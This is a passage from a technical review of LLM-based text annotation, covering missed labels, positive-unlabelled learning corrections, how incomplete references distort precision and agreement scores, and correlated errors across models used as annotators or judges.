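Pramanik and colleagues attribute the overuse of fallback labels to the instructions. But Claude had the same instructions and used "neutral" and "other" less often than people did, so they can't be the whole explanation. The team did not run the same models without the default rule, which it would have needed to do to measure the instructions' effect.

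Other causes are possible. Pramanik and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models less likely to call something hateful. The models also received the comments in a spreadsheet file rather than one at a time, so they may have analyzed each one less thoroughly.

### Long inputs and long lists

Models sometimes overlook items in a long input. Chen, Razkenari and colleagues (2026), in *Is GraphRAG Needed?*, studied systems that search a medical database and put the results into a model's prompt. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet questions with one or more correct answers, such as diseases or drugs. The prompts averaged about 15,000 tokens and mentioned 538 different entities. Of the 237 correct answers that the prompts contained, the model returned 136, or 57%.

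| Position of the correct answer among the entities in the prompt | Returned by the model |
|---|---|
| 1st | 47 of 48 (98%) |
| 2nd to 5th | 52 of 75 (69%) |
| 6th to 10th | 20 of 46 (43%) |
| 11th to 20th | 12 of 41 (29%) |
| 21st to 50th | 5 of 8 |
| After the 50th | 0 of 19 |

Adding more search results to the prompt didn't help. In one comparison, the share of all correct answers that appeared in the prompt rose from 77.5% to 83.5%, but the model still returned about 48% of all correct answers.

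The search had put the best matches first, with full descriptions, while many of the later entities appeared only in short statements about how they were related. The later answers were therefore probably harder to recognise in any position. The model may also have missed them because they came later, and separating the two effects would require repeating the test with the same entities in shuffled order.

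A question about swollen gums shows another kind of omission. The prompt contained 18 of the 21 diseases that counted as correct, and the model returned four. These were the top three results, all forms of gingivitis, and the seventh, "periodontitis". The model skipped the three results in between, which were more specific conditions such as "suppurative periapical periodontitis". Chen and colleagues compare this to a doctor who names the likely diagnoses instead of listing every match.

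On another question, about an experimental drug for high blood pressure, the prompt contained all 14 correct drugs, but the model returned only one. Several of the missing drugs were near the beginning of the prompt, so position can't explain why the model left them out. Chen and colleagues think the singular wording, "What is an investigational…", led the model to give a single answer. However, the model gave four answers to the question about gums, which was also worded in the singular ("Which disease").

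In both cases, a short answer may have been a sensible reply to the question. An annotation prompt that asks for every match could get a longer list, so the 57% isn't an estimate of recall in annotation. The study also used only one model and one dataset.

Length alone may matter less than the number of things a model has to decide. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, asked eight models to answer up to 25 questions about each tweet in a single prompt. Accuracy fell when they went from four questions to 25, but not when they kept four questions and added background text to make the prompt just as long. However, those instructions were only about 5,700 tokens long, and the models didn't need to find anything in the added text. In Farahat's data, where the remote-work statement could be buried in the text, longer job postings did have more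 misses.

### Large hierarchies and specific labels

Models are more often right about a broad category than a specific one. In *Hierarchical Text Classification Using Black Box Large Language Models*, Yoshimura and Kashima (2025) had GPT-4o-mini classify the abstracts of scientific papers into seven broad fields, such as medical sciences, and 136 specific areas within them, such as Alzheimer's disease. The table compares GPT-4o-mini's best results, which it got with five examples in the prompt, with those of a smaller model trained on 1,250 labelled abstracts.

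| Level | Number of labels | GPT-4o-mini | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad field | 7 | 71.3% | 82.6% |
| Specific area | 136 | 44.0% | 57.1% |

GPT-4o-mini chose a specific area from a list, and the researchers derived the field from that choice. A correct area therefore always gave a correct field, so the area was right for 62% of the abstracts whose field was right (44.0 / 71.3).

These results show why a broad label is the safer choice. An annotator that names only the field will be right about 71% of the time, compared with 44% if it must give a specific label. If only accuracy matters, the broad label is always better. A specific label is better only if a correct one is at least 1.6 times as useful as a correct broad one (71.3 / 44.0).

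GPT-4o-mini's results can't show whether models follow this logic, because the model had to choose a specific area. A direct test would let the model choose its level of detail and record how often it stopped before reaching a specific area.

When models can make up their own labels, they may be too specific. *LabelMate* (2026) had models write labels for 13,210 reports of software problems. Each model produced between 5,925 and 8,020 different labels and used at least 59% of them only once. A general preference for broad terms can't explain this. But inventing a narrow label is easier than choosing the right one from a fixed list of similar labels.

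Having a model choose a label one level of a hierarchy at a time doesn't necessarily help, because a mistake near the top rules out the right answer below. *Follow My Lead* (2025) tested three models on classifying logical fallacies. They were right 42% to 44% of the time when choosing directly, but only about 25% when they had to go through three levels. Accuracy of about 63% at each level would produce that result (0.63³ ≈ 0.25), though most of the errors occurred at the second level. The models could go back and change an earlier choice, but rarely did.

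Sometimes the text doesn't contain enough information for a specific label, and a more detailed codebook can't supply it. In *AutoEmpirical*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave five models a full set of definitions for the causes of software faults. The best model identified the cause in only 49% of cases. A likely reason, according to Yu and colleagues, is that the reports often lacked the code that would have shown what went wrong.

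Other categories are broader than their names suggest. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) examines why Jev, the commercial decision model, did badly on many existing datasets, and attributes the problem to unwritten annotation rules on 18 test sets and to large numbers of labels on only four. In one hate-speech dataset, Jev assigned "Incitement to Violence" to 85 posts, while the reference labels assigned it to 150, so Jev's recall for that category was at most 57%. Jev applied the name literally, but the annotators had used it more widely. A definition explaining the wider use might have raised recall.

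### What the remedies cost

Each of the remedies below targets a different cause. The table shows how many calls (separate requests to a model) they would need for 1,000 texts and 20 categories:

| Method | Calls | Likely effect on false positives |
|---|---|---|
| One list of labels per text | 1,000 | Baseline |
| One yes/no question per category | 20,000 | Can go either way |
| Examples with several labels | 1,000, with longer prompts | More, if the examples have more labels than is typical |
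| A separate "unsure" option | 1,000, plus human reading | Few, if people settle the unsure cases |
| A second pass for omissions | 2,000 | Probably more |

Asking a separate yes/no question about each label stops the labels from competing for probability. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (Kumar, 2026) tested models that fill in blanks in a text instead of writing from left to right. When all the labels were in one prompt with a blank for each answer, the model almost always put "yes" in the first blank, whatever the text. Asking about each label separately raised macro-F1 on a set of Reuters news stories from 10.9 to 38.2.

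F1 calculated from all the decisions together hardly changed. Common categories dominate that measure, so most of the improvement must have come from rarer ones. Kumar used 200 labelled examples to choose the question's wording and the cut-off for a "yes", so the method isn't purely zero-shot.

With separate questions, the larger Llama 3 model's F1 rose from 0.39 to 0.43 on emotions but fell from 0.59 to 0.51 on moral values. The smaller model's results got worse on both. On emotions, the total difference between its probabilities and the annotators' choices rose from 1.49 to 3.21 per text. A model that gave every emotion a probability of zero would differ by the average number of emotions the annotators chose. Unless they chose more than three of the seven per text on average, the smaller model must have given too much probability to emotions they hadn't chosen.

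Even a low error rate adds up over many yes/no questions. Suppose a text belongs to three of 46 categories, and the model correctly assigns 95% of the categories that apply but also assigns 2% of the 43 that don't. On average, it assigns 2.85 correct labels and 0.86 wrong ones, so precision is only 77%. Yes/no questions had the opposite effect on Qwen3-VL, which added fewer wrong objects but missed more of the right ones.

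Ma and colleagues also tested a method that needs no extra calls, which takes the highest probability each label reaches at any point in the list. It works only if the model's provider reveals the probabilities. The larger model's F1 rose from 0.59 to 0.63 on moral values and stayed the same on emotions. Comparing labels in pairs took many more calls than asking about each label separately, at 28 per text for seven emotions, and was no more accurate.

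Another possibility, proposed in *Koa-decision* (Dai, Pentyala and colleagues, 2026), is to train a model to spread its probability over all the labels that apply, so that it would need only one step to choose several. The paper's main experiments use tasks with one label per item, so they don't show whether this would reduce omissions.

The easiest change to a prompt is to add examples that have several labels. The Llama results suggest that this will make the model assign more labels, but not that the extra labels will be correct. If half the examples have several labels but only a tenth of the texts should, the model may add too many labels to match the proportion in the examples. Labelling a small sample by hand before choosing the examples can show how common multiple labels are.

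An "unsure" option would separate "no" from "can't tell", which the Bengali guidelines combined. Pramanik and colleagues propose such an option for future work but haven't tested it. If a model used it for 5% of their 58,000 comments, people would have 2,900 to read. The option also wouldn't catch comments that the model labels confidently but wrongly.

There is even less evidence for a second pass in which the model looks for labels it missed. Asking it to reconsider in the same conversation may achieve little, since the models classifying fallacies rarely changed their earlier choices. A fresh prompt that lists only the categories not yet assigned might work better. However, asking for missing labels implies that there are some, which could lead the model to add wrong ones, so the additional labels would need checking.

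### Several texts or questions in one prompt

Putting several questions in one prompt makes it cheaper to ask more of them. Labelling 100,000 texts on four questions takes 400,000 calls with one text and one question per prompt. With 25 texts and all four questions per prompt, it takes 4,000. Pipal and colleagues estimate that this would cut the cost with a mid-priced model from about $337 to less than $50.

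Researchers tested how the number of tweets per prompt affects accuracy, using 3,962 tweets from Gilardi and colleagues' data. They put between 1 and 1,000 tweets in each prompt, along with labelled examples. Six of the eight models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy with up to 100 tweets per prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points, even with 1,000. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, lost 27 to 36 points with 250 or more tweets per prompt, and many of their answers were in an unusable format.

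With up to ten questions in a prompt, every model except GPT-5-nano lost at most 2.2 points. With 25 questions, those seven models lost between 1.6 and 6.1 points. If this also holds for yes/no questions about categories, a researcher could label 1,000 texts for 20 categories in 80 calls instead of 20,000 by putting 25 texts and ten questions in each call. But the model would again give its answers one after another in the same output, so earlier answers could influence later ones.

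These small losses in accuracy could still hide a large loss of recall in a rare category. Only 35 of the 783 tweets about Section 230, or 4.5%, were in favour of the law. If a model went from finding all 35 to finding none, its accuracy on that question would fall by 4.5 points, and its average over the four questions by only about 1.1. Pipal and colleagues report that macro-F1, which would show such a loss more clearly, followed a pattern similar to accuracy's, but with so few tweets in the category it was too noisy to show whether recall had fallen.

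## What goes wrong when a missing label is read as a negative?

A model that labels a text usually returns a list of the categories that apply, but most software for training or scoring classifiers needs a table with a 1 or a 0 for every text and category. The usual conversion, known as "assume negative", writes a 0 for every category missing from the list. Nobody can then tell whether the annotator rejected a category or overlooked it.

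Wu and colleagues checked 293 randomly sampled records of changes to agent skills. With 46 possible categories, that makes 13,478 record-category pairs. Claude Opus 4.8 assigned about 740 labels, so treating every missing label as a negative would produce about 12,740 zeros. The researchers later added labels for 136 of those pairs. Only 1.1% of the zeros are wrong, but 16% of the labels that should be there are missing.

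In their survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Bekker and Davis (2018) call reading a missing label as a negative the simplest and most naive assumption, and note that people often make it anyway. It is also common in data produced without language models. Medical records list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed, and many people with diabetes have no diagnosis. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) points out that doctors may also test both ill and healthy patients but store only the positive results. A blank could then mean a negative test or no test.

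### What a classifier learns from the blanks

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, worked out what happens to a classifier trained on such a table. Each item x has a true value y, which is 1 if it belongs to the category, and a recorded value s, which is 1 if it carries the label. They assume that no label is false, so y must be 1 when s = 1 but can be 0 or 1 when s = 0. They also assume that every true positive has the same chance c of carrying a label, an assumption they call "selected completely at random".

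A classifier trained with blanks as zeros estimates the probability that an item carries a label. For that, the item must belong to the category and the annotator must have labelled it:

p(s = 1 | x) = p(y = 1 | x) × p(s = 1 | y = 1, x) = c × p(y = 1 | x)

All the classifier's probabilities are therefore too low by the same factor, c. The classifier still ranks the items correctly, but the usual rule of answering "yes" above 0.5 no longer works. If c is 0.6, a text with a 0.8 probability of belonging to the category gets 0.48 and is labelled "no". The cut-off should be 0.5c, which is 0.3 in this example.

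If c is below 0.5, even a perfectly trained classifier never predicts "yes" at the usual cutoff of 0.5, because none of its probabilities can exceed c. On the Bengali comments from Pramanik and colleagues, for example, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok each used "hateful" less than a quarter as often as people did, so c was at most 0.24 even if all their labels were right.

Elkan and Noto also found a way to train on the blanks without treating them as certain negatives. Each unlabelled item enters the training data twice, as a positive with weight w and as a negative with weight 1 − w, where

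w = (1 − c)/c × p(s = 1 | x) / (1 − p(s = 1 | x))

For the text with a probability of 48%, w is 0.62. This is lower than the original 80% because the missing label is some evidence against the text being positive, but the text is still more likely to be positive than negative.

Both corrections were tested on protein records. The positives came from a specialised database, and the unlabelled items were 4,906 records drawn at random from a general one. Earlier manual work had found that 348 of these (7.1%) belonged in the specialised database too. Both corrections did better than the best previous method.

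But the corrections need a value for c. Elkan and Noto estimate it as the average probability that the classifier gives to labelled items it has not seen in training. In a simulation with a true c of 0.2, this gave 0.193 from just 20 labelled items. The estimate is right only if all items that look like the labelled ones belong to the category. If only 80% of them do, a true c of 0.6 comes out as 0.48.

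As Bekker and Davis explain, the data alone are not enough to determine how many true positives there are. If 60 of 1,000 texts carry a label, there may be 60 true positives, all labelled, or 100 with 60% labelled (c = 0.6), or 600 with 10% labelled (c = 0.1). Choosing between these requires a further assumption or information from outside the data.

### Two formulas

Incomplete labels also distort the scores of any system that researchers test against them. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 texts belong to a category, so its prevalence π is 0.1. The reference has labels on 60 of them (c = 0.6), no false labels, and misses that are random. A classifier flags 100 texts and is right about 95, so its true precision P is 0.95. On average, the counts are:

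| | Belongs, labelled in the reference | Belongs, blank in the reference | Does not belong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags it | 57 | 38 | 5 | 100 |
| Classifier does not | 3 | 2 | 895 | 900 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 900 | 1,000 |

If a classifier flags N items, P × N of them are right. The reference has labels on a share c of those, so only c × P × N count as right. Dividing by N gives

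apparent precision = P × c

The measured precision here is 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%. The classifier made 5 false positives but appears to have made 43. Even a perfect classifier could not score above 60%.

The recall estimate is correct, because 57 of the 60 labelled texts is the same share as 95 of the 100 true positives. Bekker and Davis state the general result that when labels are missing at random, incomplete labels are enough to estimate recall but not precision. In this example, the F1 score, which combines recall and precision, falls from 0.95 to 0.71.

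The second formula gives the share of "negatives" that are really positive. Of all items, a share πc carries a label and 1 − πc does not. The unlabelled positives make up π(1 − c) of all items, so

share of negatives that are really positive = π(1 − c) / (1 − πc)

This is 0.04 / 0.94, or 4.3%, because 40 of the 940 blank texts belong to the category. With the same c, it would be 0.4% at a prevalence of 1% and 14.6% at a prevalence of 30%. So almost all the negatives for a rare category are correct. But the classifier's apparent precision is 57% in all three cases, because the first formula doesn't contain π.

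Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, show how to correct this distortion. If α is the share from the second formula, and the classifier has recall R and flags a share F of the unlabelled items, its true false-positive rate is (F − αR) / (1 − α). In the example, F is 43/940 and the corrected rate is 0.56%, which matches the true 5 in 900. Without the correction, the rate would appear to be 4.6%.

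Reading missing labels as negatives distorts measures of ranking much less. A common one is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative. By Jain and colleagues' formula, a perfect classifier would appear to score 1 − α/2, which is 0.98 here.

### When the misses follow a pattern

Random misses multiply every system's precision by the same factor c, so the most precise system still ranks first. But real misses are seldom random. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) point out in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that the labelled positives are often the easier or more obvious ones. For instance, Claude Opus 4.8 mainly left out secondary labels, and Qwen-2.5-7B missed remote jobs more often in long postings.

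Suppose that 60 of the 100 true positives are clear and 40 are hard, and that the annotator labelled 54 of the clear ones and 6 of the hard ones, so c is still 0.6. A cautious classifier flags 60 texts, of which 57 are clear positives and 3 are errors. A thorough classifier flags 100 texts, of which 57 are clear positives, 38 are hard positives and 5 are errors. On average, the reference would have labels for 90% of the clear positives each classifier found and 15% of the hard ones.

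| | Cautious classifier | Thorough classifier |
|---|---|---|
| True precision | 95% | 95% |
| True recall | 57% | 95% |
| True F1 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Apparent precision | 85.5% | 57% |
| Apparent recall | 85.5% | 95% |
| Apparent F1 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

The worse classifier scores much higher because it misses the same texts as the annotator. The formula P × c still holds if c is calculated for the items each system found, but c then differs between systems.

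In training, the constant c becomes a probability e(x) that depends on the item. Bekker and Davis show that the ranking stays correct if more clear-cut items are more likely to be labeled. The ranking can be wrong if labeling depends on something else, such as length. By Farahat's figures, Qwen found 55% of the remote jobs in the shortest fifth of postings and 37% in the longest fifth. A classifier trained on Qwen's labels would score a long posting with a 90% chance of being remote at 33% and a short posting with a 65% chance at 36%, so the short posting would rank higher.

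Bekker and colleagues found that allowing for bias in which items get labelled improves classifiers, even when nobody knows exactly how the bias arose. But according to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, most methods for doing this need either an estimate of every item's chance of being labelled or restrictive assumptions about how the labelling worked.

Labels can also be missing because the categories changed. Hsieh, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Active Refinement for Multi-Label Learning*, consider projects that start with a broad category such as "animal" and later split it into narrower ones such as "cat" and "dog". None of the older pictures has a label for the new categories, so c is 0 for all of them. If the broad labels are complete, a picture without the label "animal" can safely get a 0 for "cat". But a picture labelled "animal" may show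 a cat, and giving all such pictures a 0 would train a classifier to treat the cats in them as negatives.

### Ignoring the blanks in training

Neural networks take longer to learn the wrong zeros than the correct ones. In *Large Loss Matters in Weakly Supervised Multi-Label Classification*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022) kept one randomly chosen label for each training photograph, set all the others to 0, and tracked the network's error on every label. In MS-COCO, the error for most correct zeros was highest during the first pass through the data, but for 83% of the wrong zeros it peaked later. The network apparently learned to recognise the objects from other pictures before it memorised the wrong zeros.

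Kim and colleagues used this delay to find suspicious zeros. Their methods ignore the zeros with the largest errors or change them to 1 during training, and did better than earlier approaches on several image collections. But the labels in these experiments were mostly missing at random. If an annotator consistently overlooks one kind of object, the network may never learn to recognise it, and then the wrong zeros would not produce large errors.

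Graehl tested a simpler remedy in 2026 with labels from a language model. The task was to find names, addresses and other personal information in text so that software can remove it. Gemma-4-31B, which tends to mark fewer spans than GPT-6-Luna, annotated 1,652 of the training examples. One version of the training treated every token Gemma had left unmarked as a negative. The other ignored those tokens and used only the ones Gemma had marked. Other examples had full annotations, and both versions treated their unmarked tokens as negatives.

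| Measure | Change from ignoring unmarked tokens (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Character recall | +2.8 | 2.4 to 3.2 |
| Character precision | −0.3 | −0.4 to −0.2 |
| Character F1 | +1.5 | 1.2 to 1.7 |
| Overlap with the correct spans, including their exact type | +0.1 | −0.2 to 0.4 |

The tagger found more of the personal information but was no better at telling the types apart. Precision fell slightly because the training no longer penalised the tagger for marking text that Gemma had correctly left unlabelled. The change is still worthwhile for removing personal information, since a missed name stays visible and a false positive only hides a harmless word.

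Graehl also tried counting the unmarked tokens as negatives with 5% or 20% of the normal weight, and both versions had lower recall and F1 than ignoring them. The treatment of unmarked tokens may have mattered more than the labels themselves, since replacing the tagger's own labels for these examples with Gemma's raised F1 for exact types by 0.3 points and made no clear difference to character F1.

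The result comes from two training runs that ignored the blanks and one that did not. The intervals account for variation in the test documents but not between training runs, so they are probably too narrow. The Gemma examples also made up only 10% of the training samples. If a single model had labelled the whole dataset, ignoring every blank would leave no negatives, and the tagger could reach zero training error by marking everything.

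### Human labels with the same gaps

Even a careful human dataset can leave out many correct labels. Each photograph in MS-COCO has five captions written for it, and tests of image search traditionally count only those five as correct, although a caption like "A man taking a swing at a tennis ball" fits many photographs. In *ECCV Caption*, Chun, Kim and colleagues (2022) had five models propose matches for 1,261 photographs and 1,332 captions, and crowd workers judged about 43,000 of the proposed pairs.

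About 97% of the original matches were right, but they included only 21% of the captions that fit a given photograph and 14% of the photographs that fit a given caption. In the corrected data, a caption fits 8.5 photographs on average instead of one. A system that returned exactly the photographs that fit would have scored a precision of about 12% against the original labels.

The true recall may be even lower, because the workers saw only pairs that at least one of the models had ranked highly. But the team also counted pairs that workers judged only partly right, which makes the original labels look less complete.

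When Chun and colleagues re-ranked 25 models on the corrected data, the order changed considerably. The correlation between an old ranking and the new one was 0.47, where 1 means an identical order. Part of the change comes from a new scoring method, which takes more than the top result into account.

Text search has a similar problem. To train a search system, developers give it a query, a relevant passage and "hard negatives", which are passages that resemble the query but have no label. In collections such as MS MARCO, human assessors looked at only a few passages per query and marked the relevant ones. Choosing the unlabelled passages that look most relevant therefore tends to select relevant passages that the assessors didn't mark. Among these passages, π is much higher than in the collection as a whole, and by the second formula, so is the share of false negatives.

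Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, had GPT-4o-mini look for relevant passages among the hard negatives and GPT-4o check its findings. They report that up to 56% of the training queries in MS MARCO had at least one relevant passage among their negatives, although the counts in the same paper (326,301 of 485,823) give 67%. In a collection about scientific papers, the figure was 3%. A query counts as affected even if only one of its roughly 25 negatives is relevant, so the share of negatives that are actually relevant is much smaller than either MS MARCO figure.

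The team then trained two search models on different versions of the data. The scores below are averages over 16 test collections, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how well a system orders its top ten results:

| Treatment of the passages that GPT-4o judged relevant | E5 (base) | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Kept as negatives | 0.508 | 0.504 |
| Deleted | 0.511 | 0.502 |
| Relabelled as relevant | 0.515 | 0.518 |

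Relabelling the passages worked best for both models, while deleting them made little difference. The gains from relabelling were small, at 0.7 points overall for E5 and 1.4 for Qwen. On the seven collections whose training data the models had not seen, E5 gained 2.0 points and Qwen gained 1.3.

Many of the new labels may still be wrong. On 670 passages that people also judged, GPT-4o's kappa with them was only 0.39. For a query about which of two magazines, *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur*, is about food, GPT-4o accepted a passage about *Food & Wine*, which is on the right subject but doesn't answer the question. Other queries were so vague that almost any passage on the subject would count as relevant. The better search results suggest that the relabelling fixed more errors than it introduced, but they don't show how many of the original negatives were false.

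### Right answers that count as wrong

A system can also lose points for an answer that is in the reference if the two don't match exactly. Graehl gives the example of Gemma marking "Amara Bell" as one name where the reference marked "Amara" and "Bell" separately. Exact scoring counts this as one false positive and two misses. Gemma's annotations of 61 English documents had an F1 of 78.0% when the boundaries had to match exactly, and the same annotations had an F1 of 97.2% when the scoring compared individual characters.

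For longer answers, researchers often use another language model as a judge, and the judge can be too strict. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked 20 models to state everything they knew about subjects from Wikipedia. A judge, Gemma 4 26B, compared the statements with passages from Wikipedia and up to 20 web documents per subject, and labelled each statement as supported, contradicted or neither. Only supported statements counted as correct, so a statement labelled "neither" lowered precision as much as a contradicted one.

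For Gemini 3 Flash, the judge found 39% of the statements supported, 4% contradicted and 57% neither. Some of that 57% are probably true, because 20 documents contained on average only 41% of the information that Giordano and Razniewski found in 200. Others may be invented. The scores don't separate the two, so a model that states obscure but correct facts will look less precise than one that states only widely reported facts. GPT-5 Nano had the highest precision, at 83%, but covered only 9% of the facts in the reference.

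The judge also checked whether each fact in the reference appeared in a model's answer. One model described the Ramal de Braga in Portugal as a railway line and gave its connections, operator and length. The judge did not credit the model with the reference fact that this is a branch line, because no statement used those words. A railway line need not be a branch line, but Giordano and Razniewski consider the judge too literal in such cases.

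They found that in 7% of its explanations for a "neither" verdict on a reference fact, the judge objected that the fact was not stated explicitly. Since about 75% of the reference facts got that verdict, the judge may have read too literally for about 5% of all the facts. Crediting all of these would raise the models' average recall from 19% to about 24%, so most of the facts counted as missing were absent from the models' answers.

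## Why can annotators agree while the labels are incomplete?

Researchers rarely have reference labels for all their data, so they often have two or more annotators label the same items and report how often they agree. High agreement suggests that another annotator would give similar labels. It doesn't show that the labels are right, because two annotators who overlook the same item also agree about it.

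### Agreement on a rare category

Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 news articles report a protest. Two models each label 20 articles "protest", and all these labels are correct, so each model has a precision of 100% and a recall of 40%. Their agreement depends on how many of the 20 articles are the same:

| Protests both models found | Articles with the same label from both | Kappa | Protests at least one model found |
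|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 960 (96.0%) | −0.02 | 40 |
| 8 | 976 (97.6%) | 0.39 | 32 |
| 20 | 1,000 (100%) | 1 | 20 |

In the first row, the models agree on 960 articles (96%), but both answer "no" on all of them, so they have no protests in common. Each model answers "no" 98% of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02 = 96.08% of articles. Kappa is (0.96 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or −0.02.

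Kappa shows the problem in the first row but not in the last, where it is perfect even though both models miss the same 30 protests and find the same 20. Each model's recall is 40% in every row, but the pair with the highest kappa finds the fewest protests in total.

The middle row assumes that the two models miss protests independently. A model that finds 40% of all protests should then find 40% of the 20 that the other model found, which is 8. If the category is also rare and there are no false positives, kappa (0.39 here) is close to recall (0.40). A high kappa would therefore be good evidence that the labels are complete if annotators missed items independently.

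Pramanik and colleagues had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label the same fifth of their Bengali comments, and the sarcasm labels resemble the first row. About 96% of the comments got a "no" from all four models, and none got a "yes" from all four. When one model labelled a comment sarcastic, the other three nearly always labelled it not sarcastic. Any two models gave the same label about 98% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was −0.0011.

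All four models answered "no" on hatefulness for about 95% of the comments, yet kappa was about 0.39, higher than for sarcasm, because they flagged more of the same comments. But compared with people, the models under-used "hateful" even more than "sarcastic", so the higher kappa didn't mean that fewer labels were missing.

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, found the same gap between percentage agreement and kappa. They had small models judge whether a chatbot's medical answers recommended lab tests or specialists:

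| Pair of models | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and OLMo | 97.58% | 0.000 |
| Llama and Qwen | 96.22% | 0.000 |
| OLMo and Qwen | 96.24% | 0.375 |

These figures are consistent with Llama never answering "yes". OLMo would then have labeled 2.42% of the answers "yes" and Qwen 3.78%, which reproduces the kappa of 0.375 in the last row. So the pair with the highest percentage agreement apparently included a model that never used the "yes" label.

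### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A high kappa is less reassuring if models often go wrong on the same items. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied this with multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

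Some of this similarity may come from the questions. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and an error in the answer key means that every model that answers correctly is counted as making the same mistake.

In a task with two possible answers, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer, so what matters is how often they are wrong on the same items. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for models choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Five small open models, which were about 66% accurate, had an average error correlation of 0.20.

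A standard formula converts this correlation, ρ, into the number of independent votes that n annotators are worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The three strong models were equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or 1.4, independent votes. A panel of eleven strong and weak models was equivalent to 3.8, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate, at 91.5% compared with 93.3%. More independent annotators therefore don't necessarily produce better labels.

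Mistakes in the reference labels may account for part of the 0.56 correlation. Suppose the reference is wrong on 4% of the items and all three models label those items correctly. Those items would be counted as errors for every model and would make up half of each model's 8% error rate. The correlation would then be about 0.48 even if the models' real errors were unrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors made little difference, but they report that check for the less accurate models, whose mistakes far outnumber those in the reference.

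*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used more reliable reference labels, each the majority choice of 100 people. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Together, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the "wrong" answers may be defensible.

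Using models with different designs can reduce the errors that annotators share. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) reports that, in text classification, text-generating models misclassified the same documents more often with one another than with RoBERTa, a smaller trained model. The paper therefore recommends keeping RoBERTa among the annotators.

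But models can make similar judgments even when their designs differ. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. All five judged texts against written criteria, such as the grammar of an essay. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the models agreed with one another more than with the human labels.

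The researchers then checked how the three language models had answered 84 of the items on these datasets where Jev made its most confident errors. In 242 of 252 cases (96%), the models had given the same wrong answer as Jev. The expected rate was 50%, based on how often each model gave that answer to other items with the same criterion and human label. For the Decider's most confident errors, the models gave the same wrong answer in 86.5% of cases, compared with an expected 48%.

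Not all of these are clear mistakes. Several people had rated the items behind 72 of Jev's 84 errors, and they disagreed with each other on 62 of those. The shared omission is easier to see in the scores for essays by language learners. In the human labels, 36.3% of the scores were at level 4 or 5, compared with at most 4.2% for Jev and the three language models. Rounding exaggerates this gap, because nearly half the human averages fell halfway between two levels and the researchers rounded them up. Still, anyone who compared only the four models' labels would have found agreement that high scores were rare.

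Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the models may share training data, avoid top scores, or lack conventions that the human raters knew but the written criteria left out. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Models can also share a tendency to add labels. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) used Claude models to label the instructions software developers write for AI agents, using 16 types from an earlier study. Kappa was 0.67 to 0.80 between models but only 0.46 to 0.52 between the models and the earlier study's human coders. The model used for the full dataset assigned more types than the human coders did.

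Zarzycki also labelled 60 statements without seeing the models' labels, and chose the same broad subject area as the models for only 43% to 50% of them. There was only one human reviewer, so this comparison can't show how well two people would have agreed. All the models came from one company, and models from different companies might have agreed less.

Models don't always agree closely. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation*, the average kappa between seven models was 0.23 on six features of rituals, such as whether people marched in step, compared with 0.57 between two human coders. Here the researchers would have had warning that many of the labels were wrong if they had checked how well the models agreed.

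### Using a second model as a checker

A researcher can ask a second model to review the first one's output instead of labelling everything twice. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models as reviewers of feedback that models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by school students. People had marked each piece of feedback from six of the models as valid or invalid.

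Most reviewers recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, a reviewer who recognised 96% of the valid feedback and 25% of the invalid feedback would be right 91% of the time (0.96 × 0.925 + 0.25 × 0.075) but would miss three quarters of the invalid feedback.

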